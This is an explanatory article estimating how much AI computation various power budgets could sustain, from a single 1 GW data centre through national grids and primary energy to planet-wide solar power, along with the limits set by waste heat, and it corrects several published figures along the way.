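# How Much AI Computation the Energy Supply Could Support: Estimating the Upper Bounds

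## What the calculation bounds and the quantities it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computer chips, which use a little electrical energy for each step of arithmetic and give it off as heat. A fixed supply of power can therefore sustain only so much computation. The upper bound is the power that AI could draw multiplied by the most arithmetic that hardware could do with each unit of energy. The method is the same for one data centre (a building or campus filled with computers), a national grid, the whole Earth or the Sun.

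Arguments about how many AI workers there could one day be, or how fast an economy staffed by them could grow, often rely on an upper bound of this kind. Published totals vary widely. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's 1964 ranking of civilisations by the power they command, and estimates 2e25 (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) operations per second for all the energy humanity uses today and about 4e38 for the full output of a star like the Sun. Both totals assume the same hardware. Estimates that also assume better hardware are even further apart.

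### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line, with a second line for anyone who wants to count AI systems instead of operations:

> sustained compute = power budget × energy share × FLOP/J ÷ PUE
>
> number of AI instances = sustained compute ÷ compute per instance

The power budget is the total continuous power, in watts, that an estimate assumes is available, and the energy share is the fraction of it that goes to AI. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and FLOP/J is the number of these operations the hardware performs per joule of energy. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) corrects for power that doesn't reach the computing equipment, and is a data centre's total power divided by the power that does. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling and power conversion use 0.3 watts for every watt of computing. An AI instance is one running copy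 of an AI system. Many authors assume that an instance needs as much compute as one human brain is estimated to perform, often 1e15 FLOP per second, and call that amount a brain-equivalent.

Each loss should be counted in only one term. Sharma counts cooling twice when estimating today's data centres, first as a reason for choosing a low FLOP/J and again by dividing by a PUE of 1.3. The resulting error is at most 30%, which hardly matters here. Relying on the rated power in chips' data sheets can cause a larger error, because other processors, memory and network gear in the same racks also draw power, and PUE does not cover them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get the power of the whole site.

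### Units, and the mistakes they invite

A joule is an amount of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second. Multiplying watts by FLOP/J cancels the joules and leaves floating-point operations per second. Electricity statistics usually come in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) running continuously amounts to 8.76 TWh a year.

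Computation has the same split between rates and amounts. FLOP/s is a rate, while FLOP/year is the total over a year, which is larger by a factor of 3.15e7, the number of seconds in a year. The computation needed to train one of the largest recent language models is an amount, around 1e26 FLOP (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Older texts often write "FLOPS" for the rate, so it is worth checking whether an author means a rate or an amount.

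Chip makers advertise peak performance, the rate a chip would reach with every arithmetic unit busy all the time. Sustained performance, the rate achieved in real work, is lower because the units sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the ratio of sustained to peak performance. Peak performance also depends on precision, the number of bits that represent each number, because multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy. In Sharma's table, Nvidia's B200 chip peaks at about 4e12 FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers, and its successor, the R200, peaks at about 2.5e13 FLOP/J with 4-bit numbers. Both figures are for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero but the maker still counts them. El Capitan, a supercomputer built for science, sustains only 5.9e10 FLOP/J with 64-bit numbers. Sharma uses a sustained 1e12 FLOP/J for AI work in 2026.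 Using the 4-bit peak instead would make the estimate for the same building 25 times as high.

The bound also depends on whether the calculation starts from primary energy or electricity. Primary energy is energy as found in fuels, sunlight, wind or uranium, before any losses in conversion to electricity. Humanity uses about 620 exajoules of it a year, or 2.0e13 watts. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh (International Energy Agency, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), or 3.3e12 watts, about a sixth of the primary figure. A budget that starts from primary energy therefore needs an additional factor for conversion to electricity. Sharma's figure of 2e25 omits this factor, which amounts to assuming that a joule of coal reaches the chip as a joule of electricity.

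The calculation multiplies its terms together, so a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. Most disagreements on this subject are best measured in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude. PUE typically lies between 1.2 and 1.5, so it has little effect on the total, whereas raising the power budget from humanity's present energy use to the output of a star increases the total by thirteen orders of magnitude.

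### What kind of limit

People use the word "limit" for three different things here, and an argument can go wrong by starting with one and finishing with another.

Physics limits how much computation a joule can support. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3e-21 joules of heat (the Landauer limit), so one joule allows at most about 3.5e20 erasures. A floating-point operation on an ordinary chip involves many erasures, so the physical limit in FLOP/J is well below that number, though still far above what any existing machine achieves. Sharma reports this limit only as a "logical ceiling".

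The limit of known engineering is lower and less certain. Competent engineers can disagree about it, as they cannot about Landauer's floor, because it depends on how far designers can improve CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, and on the kinds of power plants and cooling systems that people already know how to build.

The amount that people would pay for or permit is usually lower still. IEA (2026), the agency's latest report on AI, puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at 40,000 to 50,000 US dollars per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant. Waits for a grid connection reach five or ten years in many places. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth 98 billion dollars were blocked or delayed. Changes in prices or planning rules could shift these limits within a few years.

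An upper bound is a figure that computation cannot exceed, not a forecast of how much there will be. The product is a true upper bound only if every factor is at its maximum and PUE is at its minimum, and published totals often don't meet this condition. Sharma reaches 2e25 by allotting AI all the energy humanity uses, but at 2026 efficiency, so the figure bounds only today's hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI chips has been improving by roughly 40% a year, and a decade at that pace would raise the total 29-fold. A correct bound can still be useless if it is so high that nobody has proposed anything near it.

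### Where things stand in late 2026

The IEA builds its estimate of data-centre electricity from shipments of servers, the machines that do the computing. For all the world's data centres it arrives at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, as set out in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The market research firm Gartner has a slightly lower number for 2025 and expects a 26% rise in 2026, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). The two organisations differ by only 8%. Another year of 17% growth would bring the IEA's total to 567 TWh, almost exactly Gartner's figure for 2026, so about 65 GW is a safe number for now. (The IEA's newest outlook, of November 2026, mainly concerns 2030, for which it expects about 1,000 TWh, as reported by Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.)

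AI's share is harder to estimate because nobody meters it separately. The IEA counts "AI-focused" data centres, which have many servers built around accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It projects that their consumption will more than triple to about 465 TWh in 2030, which implies at most 155 TWh in 2025. Gartner counts the AI servers themselves, in figures reported in Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026). Epoch AI infers chip sales from the financial documents of five large manufacturers, then multiplies the number of chips by their rated power and by the overhead of 2.5.

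| Source | What it counts | Published figure | As continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| Gartner, in IANS | All data centres, 2025 | 447 TWh | 51 GW |
| Gartner, in IANS | All data centres, 2026 | 565 TWh | 64 GW |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, 2025 | up to 155 TWh (implied) | 18 GW |
| Gartner, in Joule Post | AI-optimised servers, 2025 | 95 TWh | 11 GW |
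| Gartner, in Joule Post | AI-optimised servers, 2026 | 175 TWh | 20 GW |
| Epoch AI | All AI chips sold, at full load, end of 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW (capacity) |

Estimates of AI power demand for 2025 range from 11 to 30 GW, mostly because they measure different things. Gartner's estimate appears to leave out cooling. The IEA's covers whole sites, averaged over the year, but excludes AI work in ordinary data centres. Epoch AI's is a capacity figure, the power the chips would need if they all ran at full power at once on the last day of the year. According to Epoch AI, sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so 30 GW of capacity implies an average draw of 18–24 GW. Since AI's power demand has been roughly doubling every year, the average over 2025 must have been lower than the December figure. After these corrections, the three estimates are within a factor of two of each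 other.

Capacity and consumption are easy to confuse. Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, describes AI data centres as "using" 29.6 GW in late 2025, including 11.8 GW for the chips. The ratio of the two figures is 2.5, and the article makes the same comparison with New York State's peak demand as Epoch AI does, so the 29.6 GW is almost certainly Epoch AI's capacity estimate and not independent confirmation of it. Epoch AI's survey of individual sites, based on satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, provides more independent evidence. It covers 99 AI data centres with a total capacity of 20.4 GW, which is only part of the world total.

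A reasonable round estimate of AI's power use in late 2026 is 30 GW, which is probably right to within a factor of two. That is about 1% of the world's electricity and 0.15% of its primary energy. Gartner's figure of 175 TWh for AI servers this year, reported in *AI servers set to out-consume every traditional data center by 2027* (Collins, 2026), comes to about 26 GW once cooling is added at a PUE of 1.3. One more doubling of the existing 30 GW of capacity would give 60 GW, with perhaps 36 to 48 GW in use. That looks high given Gartner's figure and its forecast that AI servers will not overtake conventional ones in electricity use until 2027.

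The estimate of installed compute comes from the same sales records. Epoch AI expresses it in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2022, and compares chips by their peak rate on 8-bit numbers. The stock had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and Epoch AI's May estimate was around 20 million. One H100 peaks at about 2e15 8-bit operations per second, so the two figures correspond to 3e22 and 4e22 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* used hardware spending to estimate that all the world's computers in 2015 had a combined capacity of between 2e20 and 1.5e21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts now marks that page as out of date, and its estimate was for higher-precision arithmetic, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

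Chip sales and power figures can be used to check the efficiency assumption. At the end of 2025, the stock of AI chips had a peak of 3e22 FLOP/s and needed 30 GW at full load, including overhead, which gives 1e12 FLOP per joule at peak. Sharma also uses 1e12, but as a sustained rate. If utilisation were 40%, the 2025 stock would have sustained about 4e11 FLOP per joule. So 1e12 fits the newest hardware better than the average chip in use, though it is a convenient round number for an example.

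### A 1-gigawatt data centre from start to finish

Data centres of this size now exist. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which had about 1,037 megawatts of computing power in November 2026.

Suppose a site draws 1 GW from the grid continuously and runs only AI. The power budget is 1e9 watts and the energy share is 1. Dividing by a PUE of 1.3 leaves 7.7e8 watts for the computing equipment. At a sustained 1e12 FLOP/J, the site performs 7.7e20 FLOP/s, or 2.4e28 FLOP over a year. If the whole site could work on a single job, it would finish a large training run of 1e26 FLOP in about 36 hours. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain-equivalent, the site provides 770,000 brain-equivalents, each drawing 1,300 watts from the grid, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

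Small changes of definition shift the result. If the gigawatt refers to computing equipment alone, as in Epoch AI's ranking, there is no division by PUE and the result is one million. A site that averages 70% of its capacity supports 540,000. With the older chips' 4e11 FLOP/J, the result is about 310,000. These results are all within a factor of four of each other. Estimates of the brain figure differ by far more than that, and at the 1e16 FLOP/s that Sharma prefers, the same building supports 77,000.

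## Choosing a power budget, from one data centre to all the sunlight reaching Earth

The power budget can vary more than any other term in the calculation. The largest AI site now running can draw about a billion watts, while Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, 170 million times as much. The right budget depends on the question. It is the power that sites and grids will be able to deliver by 2030 if the question is how many AI systems could run then, and total sunlight if the question is whether energy would stop an economy from growing a thousandfold.

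| Tier | What the figure includes | Power (W) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI site running | Computing equipment at full load, November 2026 | 1.0e9 | – |
| Largest planned AI programme | Target capacity of several sites together | 1.0e10 | 10 |
| US electricity | Gross generation, 2025 average | 5.4e11 | 54 |
| Chinese electricity | Gross generation, 2025 average | 1.2e12 | 2.2 |
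| World electricity | Gross generation, 2025 average | 3.7e12 | 3.0 |
| World primary energy | Fuels before conversion losses, plus renewable electricity | 2.0e13 | 5.4 |
| Solar power from a tenth of all land | Average electricity from desert sites with ordinary panels, after storage losses | 2.2e14 | 11 |
| Solar power from the whole surface | Average electricity, from Carl Shulman's 2020 estimate | 2e16 | 90 |
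| All sunlight reaching Earth | Light at the top of the atmosphere, before any losses | 1.7e17 | 9 |

The rows measure different quantities. The two AI rows give power capacity, which sites rarely use in full. The primary energy and sunlight rows give power before conversion to electricity, and the remaining rows give average electrical power. Collectors on the ground can't gather more power than the last row shows, though collectors in orbit could.

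### AI sites, running and planned

In Epoch AI's November ranking, New Carlisle, with 1 GW of computing equipment, is just ahead of xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts (MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. The ranking is based on the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, rather than a site's average demand. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

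Announced figures are usually larger and describe planned capacity. Stargate, OpenAI's programme with Oracle and SoftBank, had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity toward a 10 GW target, according to Quartz (2026). That total covers several sites, and most of it is not yet running. Because its backers could still cancel or delay parts of it, the total can serve as a power budget for a future year but not for this one.

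Figures for single sites also go out of date faster than anything else in the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the leading data centres of mid-2024 had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, and forecasts the equivalent of 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026.

### National grids and world electricity

American power plants generated 4,772 TWh in 2025 and Chinese plants 10,575 TWh, out of a world total of 32,202 TWh, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). As average power, that is 545 GW for the United States, 1,207 GW for China and 3,676 GW for the world. China generates more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India together.

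These are gross figures, measured at the generator, so they include the power that plants use themselves. Other statistics measure electricity closer to the user. Switchgear Magazine, reporting data from the energy think tank Ember, puts 2025 demand at 31,779 TWh for the world and 4,536 TWh for the United States, 5% below the American gross figure. For China the two sources differ by only 2 TWh, so they evidently don't treat every country in the same way. The IEA's figure for world consumption, 28,600 TWh, is 11% below gross generation, mostly because of losses in power lines and the plants' own use. A data centre on the grid can draw only on the power left after those losses, which is 3.3e12 watts instead of 3.7e12. The difference is small enough to ignore in most estimates, provided that one country's gross generation isn't compared with another's consumption.

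A more serious mistake is to use nameplate capacity, the most that a plant can produce, in place of average output. The two are close for a nuclear reactor but far apart for solar panels, because a panel's rating assumes strong midday sun. The world installed a record 511 GW of solar capacity in 2025, and solar generation rose by 650 TWh, which is an average of 74 GW. The comparison is rough because panels installed late in the year had produced little by its end, but entering 511 GW in the formula gives an answer about seven times too high.

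Homes, factories and other users already consume all this electricity, so giving AI a budget equal to the whole American grid would require taking power from them or building a second grid of the same size. The growth in world generation, 855 TWh in 2025 or 98 GW of average power, is a better guide to how much new users can draw without displacing existing ones. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) attributes 15% of that growth to data centres. It also reports the Energy Institute's first estimate of total data-centre use, 788 TWh in 2025. This is 60% above the IEA's 485 TWh, so data-centre statistics are less settled than the agreement between the IEA and Gartner suggested. Totals for national and world generation don't depend on which estimate is right.

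A country's grid doesn't put a firm ceiling on its data centres either. In *China is killing the US on energy*, Casey Handmer, founder of the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, told Patel that very large users would have to build their own power plants, as aluminium smelters once did. xAI's first Colossus site already runs on gas turbines that arrived by truck. This power never passes through the public grid, so a forecaster who adds up grid connections will miss it.

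### Primary energy and the losses from fuel to electricity

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules for the first time in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. That is an average of 1.9e13 watts, which the table rounds to the 2.0e13 that Sharma uses. Evans and Nam explain that in this total, coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel are measured by the energy they contain, but wind and solar by the electricity they deliver. About two-thirds of all primary energy turns into waste heat before it does anything useful.

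AI runs on electricity, so a power budget should count how much electricity the same energy would yield. Fossil fuels make up 86% of the total, or 1.6e13 watts. If power plants burned all of it at a typical efficiency of 40%, they would produce about 6.5e12 watts of electricity. Nuclear, hydro and other renewable plants already produce another 1.5e12. Together that is 8e12 watts, a little over twice what the world generates now, but it would leave no fuel for cars, ships, furnaces or boilers. An estimate that gives AI "all the energy humanity uses" should therefore start from 8e12 watts, because starting from 2e13 makes the result 2.5 times too high.

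Older primary energy totals are not quite comparable with new ones. Until 2024 the *Statistical Review* counted each unit of wind or solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy a fossil plant would have needed to generate it. Applying that method to the 2025 figures would raise the total by about 10% with no change in the energy delivered.

### Solar power from a given area of land

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre on a surface that faces the Sun directly. The average over the whole planet is a quarter of that, or 340 watts per square metre. NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* attributes the difference to two effects that each halve the average. Half of the globe is dark at any moment, and on the lit half most of the light arrives at a slant and spreads over more ground. The same ratio follows from Earth's shape, because Earth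 blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc of its own radius would, but its surface has four times the disc's area.

Both methods give a total of 1.7e17 watts. That is the disc's area of 1.28e14 square metres multiplied by 1,360 watts per square metre, or the sphere's area of 5.1e14 square metres multiplied by 340 watts per square metre.

Clouds and air stop about half of the sunlight. Land and sea absorb between 46% and 50% of the total, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Solar Radiation and Climate Experiment (SORCE)*. That works out at 156 to 170 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and all seasons. The figure for sunny deserts is higher, at around 250.

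A solar farm turns only a small part of this into steady electricity:

> average output per square metre of land = average sunlight × panel efficiency × share of the land under panels × share left after losses

Commercial panels convert a little over 20% of the light. In a solar cell, light frees electrons at a junction between two layers of semiconductor, and each junction suits one colour best. Redder light passes through unused, and bluer light loses its surplus energy as heat. Stacking junctions that suit different colours raises the theoretical maximum, from about 37% for one junction to 50% for two, 56% for three, 72% for 36 and 87% for an infinite stack. By 2020 the best laboratory cells, with six junctions, had reached 39% in ordinary sunlight and 47% in light concentrated by lenses or mirrors. Cells can reach the higher figure only under clear skies, because lenses can't focus the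 scattered light of a cloudy day.

Solar farms also leave gaps between rows so that the panels don't shade each other, and 40% coverage is a reasonable assumption. Dirt, heat, wiring and batteries might reduce output by another quarter. A desert site would then supply 250 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 15 watts per square metre of land. A data centre drawing a constant 1 GW would need 67 square kilometres.

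Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. One per cent of that is 1.5 million square kilometres, which is also the figure *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives for all the world's urban and built-up land. Solar farms covering that much desert, at 15 watts per square metre, would supply 2.2e13 watts of electricity, slightly more than all the primary energy humanity now uses. The table uses a tenth of all land, which would supply 2.2e14 watts. Deserts cover about a third of the land, though not all of them are sunny.

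The 15 watts per square metre could be much higher. Solar farms leave gaps between rows to use fewer panels, which makes sense only while land is cheaper than panels. If land became scarce, builders would close the gaps and pay for better cells. Full coverage at 39% efficiency would produce about 73 watts per square metre. A tenth of the land would then supply 1.1e15 watts, five times the figure in the table.

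The need for storage affects the cost of solar power more than the total available. A data centre runs day and night, so it needs firm power, meaning power that is available whenever it is needed. To supply 1 GW around the clock, a desert site would need about 5 GW of panels and roughly 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries for the hours without strong sun. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts worldwide battery installations in 2025 at 250 GWh, enough to move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. Chile and Australia installed enough to shift more than half of their new solar output. The 250 GWh installed worldwide could carry about 16 GW of data centres through the night. Panels and batteries on this scale would not cover a cloudy week or a northern winter, for which a site needs spare panels, a second source of power, or permission to slow its computers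 down.

### Fission, fusion and geothermal heat

Nuclear plants generated 2,845 TWh in 2025, an average of 325 GW. Matching today's total electricity generation would take eleven times as much. The roughly 8 million tonnes of uranium in known deposits would last more than a century at the present rate of use, but only about a decade at eleven times that rate. Breeder reactors would make the supply last at least 50 times as long, because they make fuel from the common form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly leave unused. Seawater holds several billion tonnes more, but at very low concentrations, and nobody extracts it commercially.

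Fusion does not yet appear in the Energy Institute's breakdown of electricity by fuel. If engineers make it work at a reasonable price, its fuel from seawater and lithium would not run short on any timescale that matters here.

The natural flow of heat out of the Earth limits the steady supply of geothermal energy. This flow is about 4.7e13 watts, or 0.09 watts per square metre, less than a hundredth of what a desert solar farm produces from the same area. Power plants would lose most of it, because heat from rock at reachable depths is too cool to convert efficiently into electricity. Drillers can exceed the natural flow by drawing down heat that the rock has stored over long periods, which makes geothermal power useful for firm supply at particular sites. But as a steady source, it can't raise a power budget above the primary-energy row.

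Fission and fusion could in principle supply much more power than that row, since neither depends on area. But heat limits very large nuclear budgets more tightly than fuel does, because both sources release heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface. Solar panels mostly divert energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

### Shulman's thousandfold estimate

In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-run effects of AI, argued that solar power on Earth could supply about a thousand times as much energy as civilisation uses. His estimate starts from all the sunlight that Earth intercepts (1.7e17 watts). He divides this by four to account for clouds, air and the angle of the light, then assumes that panels as good as the best laboratory cells cover the whole planet, including the oceans. If the cells are 47% efficient, the result is 1.7e17 ÷ 4 × 0.47 = 2e16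 watts, about a thousand times present use.

Shulman also notes that plants convert at most 3–6% of sunlight, and estimates that solar panels could produce more than a hundred times as much energy as the biosphere. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* gives 120,000 GW for land plants alone, which makes the ratio about 170. Including photosynthesis in the sea would lower the ratio.

Dividing by four looks too severe. Shulman rightly says that night lowers the average per square metre without reducing the planet's total. The same is true of slanting light, because a slanted beam delivers the same power over more ground. Only clouds and air reduce the total, by about half, which leaves roughly 8.5e16 watts at the surface. Cells at 39% efficiency, the better figure for a planet with clouds, would turn that into 3.3e16 watts, or 1,700 times present use. The estimate doesn't depend on a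 breakthrough in solar cells, since even commercial panels at 20% efficiency, with a further 15% of losses, would supply about 700 times present use.

The thousandfold increase depends heavily on the oceans, which cover 71% of the planet. Without them the increase is about 300-fold, and even that requires panels on every farm, forest and ice sheet. Shulman points to floating panels on reservoirs, where one analyst put the extra cost at 10–15% or more, and to offshore projects near islands in the Maldives. Projects in calm water close to a coast are weak evidence about the open ocean, where he accepts that costs would be higher.

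Shulman's comparison with present use, if anything, understates the increase, because it sets solar electricity against primary energy, two-thirds of which is wasted. 2e16 watts is more than 5,000 times today's electricity generation.

He bases his argument about cost on experience curves, the regular fall in a product's price each time cumulative production doubles. For solar panels he uses a fall of 20% or 30% per doubling, and he calculates that producing 5,000 times as much solar energy would make it about 15 or 75 times cheaper. But 5,000 times the solar output of 2022, two years after he wrote, is less than 1e15 watts, about a twenty-fifth of his planet-wide total. Reaching that total would take several more doublings, and if the trend held that long, costs would fall further than he says. However, the trend was observed on land and may not hold in mid-ocean.

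Demand is the harder problem. Shulman guesses that a tenfold fall in electricity prices would raise consumption severalfold, far short of a thousandfold. He expects such a build-out only if AI and robots, or centuries of population growth, had already made the economy vastly larger. So 2e16 watts is an estimate of what the technology could supply, and any argument about AI-driven growth that uses it needs a separate explanation of where the demand would come from. According to a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around is waste heat, which would probably constrain energy use before sunlight ran out.

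Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a higher multiple, estimating that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. If that multiple applies to primary energy, the result is 6e16 watts, or 70% of all the sunlight that reaches the surface, a far larger share than any solar cell yet built can convert. If it applies to electricity, the result is 1.1e16 watts, which is about half of Shulman's total and quite possible. Forethought multiplies the 3,000 by AI's share of electricity, so the electricity reading fits the rest of its calculation and is the one to use when borrowing the multiple.

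### Why published sunlight figures disagree

Published figures for the sunlight available on Earth range from 1e16 to 1.7e17 watts. Some measure the light at different points along its path, one is a convention, and one is a mistake.

| Figure (W) | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7e17 | 1,360 W/m² times the area of Earth's disc | Sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere |
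| 1.2e17 | The same, less the share reflected into space | Sunlight that air, land and sea absorb |
| 8.5e16 | About half of the arriving sunlight | Sunlight that land and sea absorb |
| 4.4e16 | A NASA fact sheet | Nothing physical: an arithmetical error |
| 1e16 | Sharma, after Kardashev and Sagan | A round mark on a scale of civilisations |

BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives the first two figures, with slightly different rounding, and puts the reflected share at about 31%. The choice between the top three figures depends on where the collector would be. For panels on the ground, the relevant figure is 8.5e16, plus a little of the light that bare ground now reflects, which they could capture.

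The error comes from NASA's *The Balance of Power in the Earth-Sun System* (2005). The fact sheet correctly states that about 342 watts fall on each square metre of Earth, averaged over a year, but gives the total as 4.4e16 watts. Multiplying 342 by Earth's whole surface area gives 1.7e17 watts. The published total matches 342 times the area of Earth's cross-section, so the calculation divides by four twice, once in the average and again in the area. Shulman's division by four leads to almost the same number, partly because he also corrects for geometry that the total already includes.

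Sharma describes 1e16 watts as the energy striking a planet from its star, the mark of a "Type I" civilisation. The number comes from a formula by the astronomer Carl Sagan, which turns Kardashev's types into a continuous scale and places Type I at exactly 1e16 watts. Earth receives 17 times that much sunlight, so the figure is a poor estimate of the incoming energy. It is a tolerable estimate of what could be captured as electricity, because it happens to be within a factor of two of Shulman's estimate for panels over the whole planet.

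Erdil and Besiroglu compare 4.4e16 watts of sunlight, a figure they take from the NASA fact sheet, with 4e13 watts of human energy use, for which they cite Our World in Data. The sunlight figure is too low, and the energy use figure is about twice the true one. No common definition of energy use explains the doubling, since even the old way of counting renewables adds only about a tenth. Together, the two errors make sunlight appear 1,100 times as large as human energy use, when it is nearly 9,000 times as large. Later in the paper, they correctly write that humanity uses around 0.01% of the energy reaching Earth, which contradicts their earlier figures.

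Their conclusion that energy use could grow by about three orders of magnitude is right only by luck, because they compare human use with raw sunlight and leave out the losses in the atmosphere and in the panels. The correct ratio of raw sunlight to human use is 9,000. If clouds and air remove half of that sunlight and panels convert 30% of the rest, energy use could grow by a factor of about 1,300.

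## Waste heat as a limit on computing on Earth

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. Chips compute by charging and discharging tiny capacitors billions of times a second, and the current warms every wire and transistor it passes through. The result stores almost none of the energy. Some energy leaves the building as light in optical fibres, but it becomes heat when the receiver absorbs it, and only a trace escapes into space as radio waves. Cooling equipment moves the heat outdoors and adds its own. A site that draws 1 GW therefore gives off about 1 GW of heat, whatever its PUE.

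A power plant usually gives off more heat than the data center it supplies. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so running a 1 GW data center on nuclear power releases about 3 GW of heat, counting both the plant and the data center. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how long a planet could support growing energy use, assume that using nuclear or fossil fuel adds about as much heat as the energy the fuel contains. A limit on heat is therefore a limit on primary energy, only part of which reaches the computers.

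### How Earth sheds heat

Earth can lose heat to the vacuum of space only by radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that an ideal radiator emits:

> radiated power = σ × area × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67e-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Earth receives an average of 340 watts per square metre from the Sun, reflects about 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 238. An ideal radiator would emit that much at 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is warmer, averaging 288 K, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases absorb most of the infrared radiation it gives off, and much of what reaches space comes from colder air higher up. The planet is warming because it currently absorbs slightly more energy than it emits, an imbalance described in Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life’s Quest for Energy* (2025).

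The heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth sheds 1% more heat when it warms by 0.25%. One per cent of 238 watts per square metre is 2.4 watts per square metre, and 0.25% of 288 K is 0.7 °C. Each extra watt per square metre therefore warms the surface by about 0.3 °C if nothing else changes.

Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Climate scientists estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds almost 4 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. That is roughly 0.8 °C for each watt per square metre, although the oceans take centuries to catch up. If added heat has the same effect as trapped heat, then:

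> eventual warming in °C ≈ 0.8 × added heat in watts ÷ 5.1e14

The divisor is Earth's surface area in square metres. The rule becomes unreliable for very large additions of heat, because the feedbacks change as the planet warms.

Balbi and Lingam compare their formula, which leaves out climate feedbacks, with climate simulations that Mark Flanner published in 2009. For 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat over the continental United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They call this good agreement, but it is weak evidence that the formula works for the whole planet, because winds carry heat out of a warm region, while the planet as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

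Humanity's present energy use, spread over the globe, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to cause about 0.03 °C of warming. Human-emitted greenhouse gases add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, according to a 2023 estimate that Balbi and Lingam cite. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, gives a range of 60 to 100 times. Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months* reports that, within months, the carbon dioxide from a single fossil-fuel plant causes more warming than the plant's heat. If an economy burned much more coal and gas, its carbon emissions would become a problem long before its waste heat did. The heat limit matters for sources that emit no carbon, above all fission and fusion.

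### The 1% cap in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on economic growth, caps the energy used for computing at 1% of the heat that Earth radiates. Epoch AI estimates this heat at 5e24 joules a year, using the Stefan-Boltzmann law and assuming that Earth radiates perfectly and has a surface temperature of 300 K. The cap is therefore 5e22 joules a year, or 1.6e15 watts.

That is about 80 times humanity's present energy use. If all of it were additional heat, it would amount to 3.1 watts per square metre, slightly more than today's greenhouse forcing. The planet would warm by 0.9 °C without feedbacks and by about 2.5 °C with them, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

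The cap is not a physical limit, and it isn't obviously safe. Epoch AI doesn't derive the 1% from a temperature target. A limit of 1 °C of extra warming, including feedbacks, would allow 6e14 watts, well under half the cap. Users of the model can vary the cap from the compute that today's energy use could support to a figure based on 100% of Earth's energy budget. The top of that range is unrealistic for an inhabited planet. Getting that much energy from reactors would raise the average temperature to about 80 °C even without feedbacks, and getting it from sunlight would require nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere.

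The derivation also has some small errors, which have little effect on the result. Its stated inputs give 7e24 joules a year, not 5e24. The correct figure is about 3.8e24, because only 238 watts per square metre escapes to space, less than the warm ground emits. That figure would lower the cap to 1.2e15 watts. A footnote elsewhere in the paper describes the same cap as 1% of Earth's solar energy budget. The numbers are similar, but a share of sunlight is a limit on collecting energy rather than on shedding heat.

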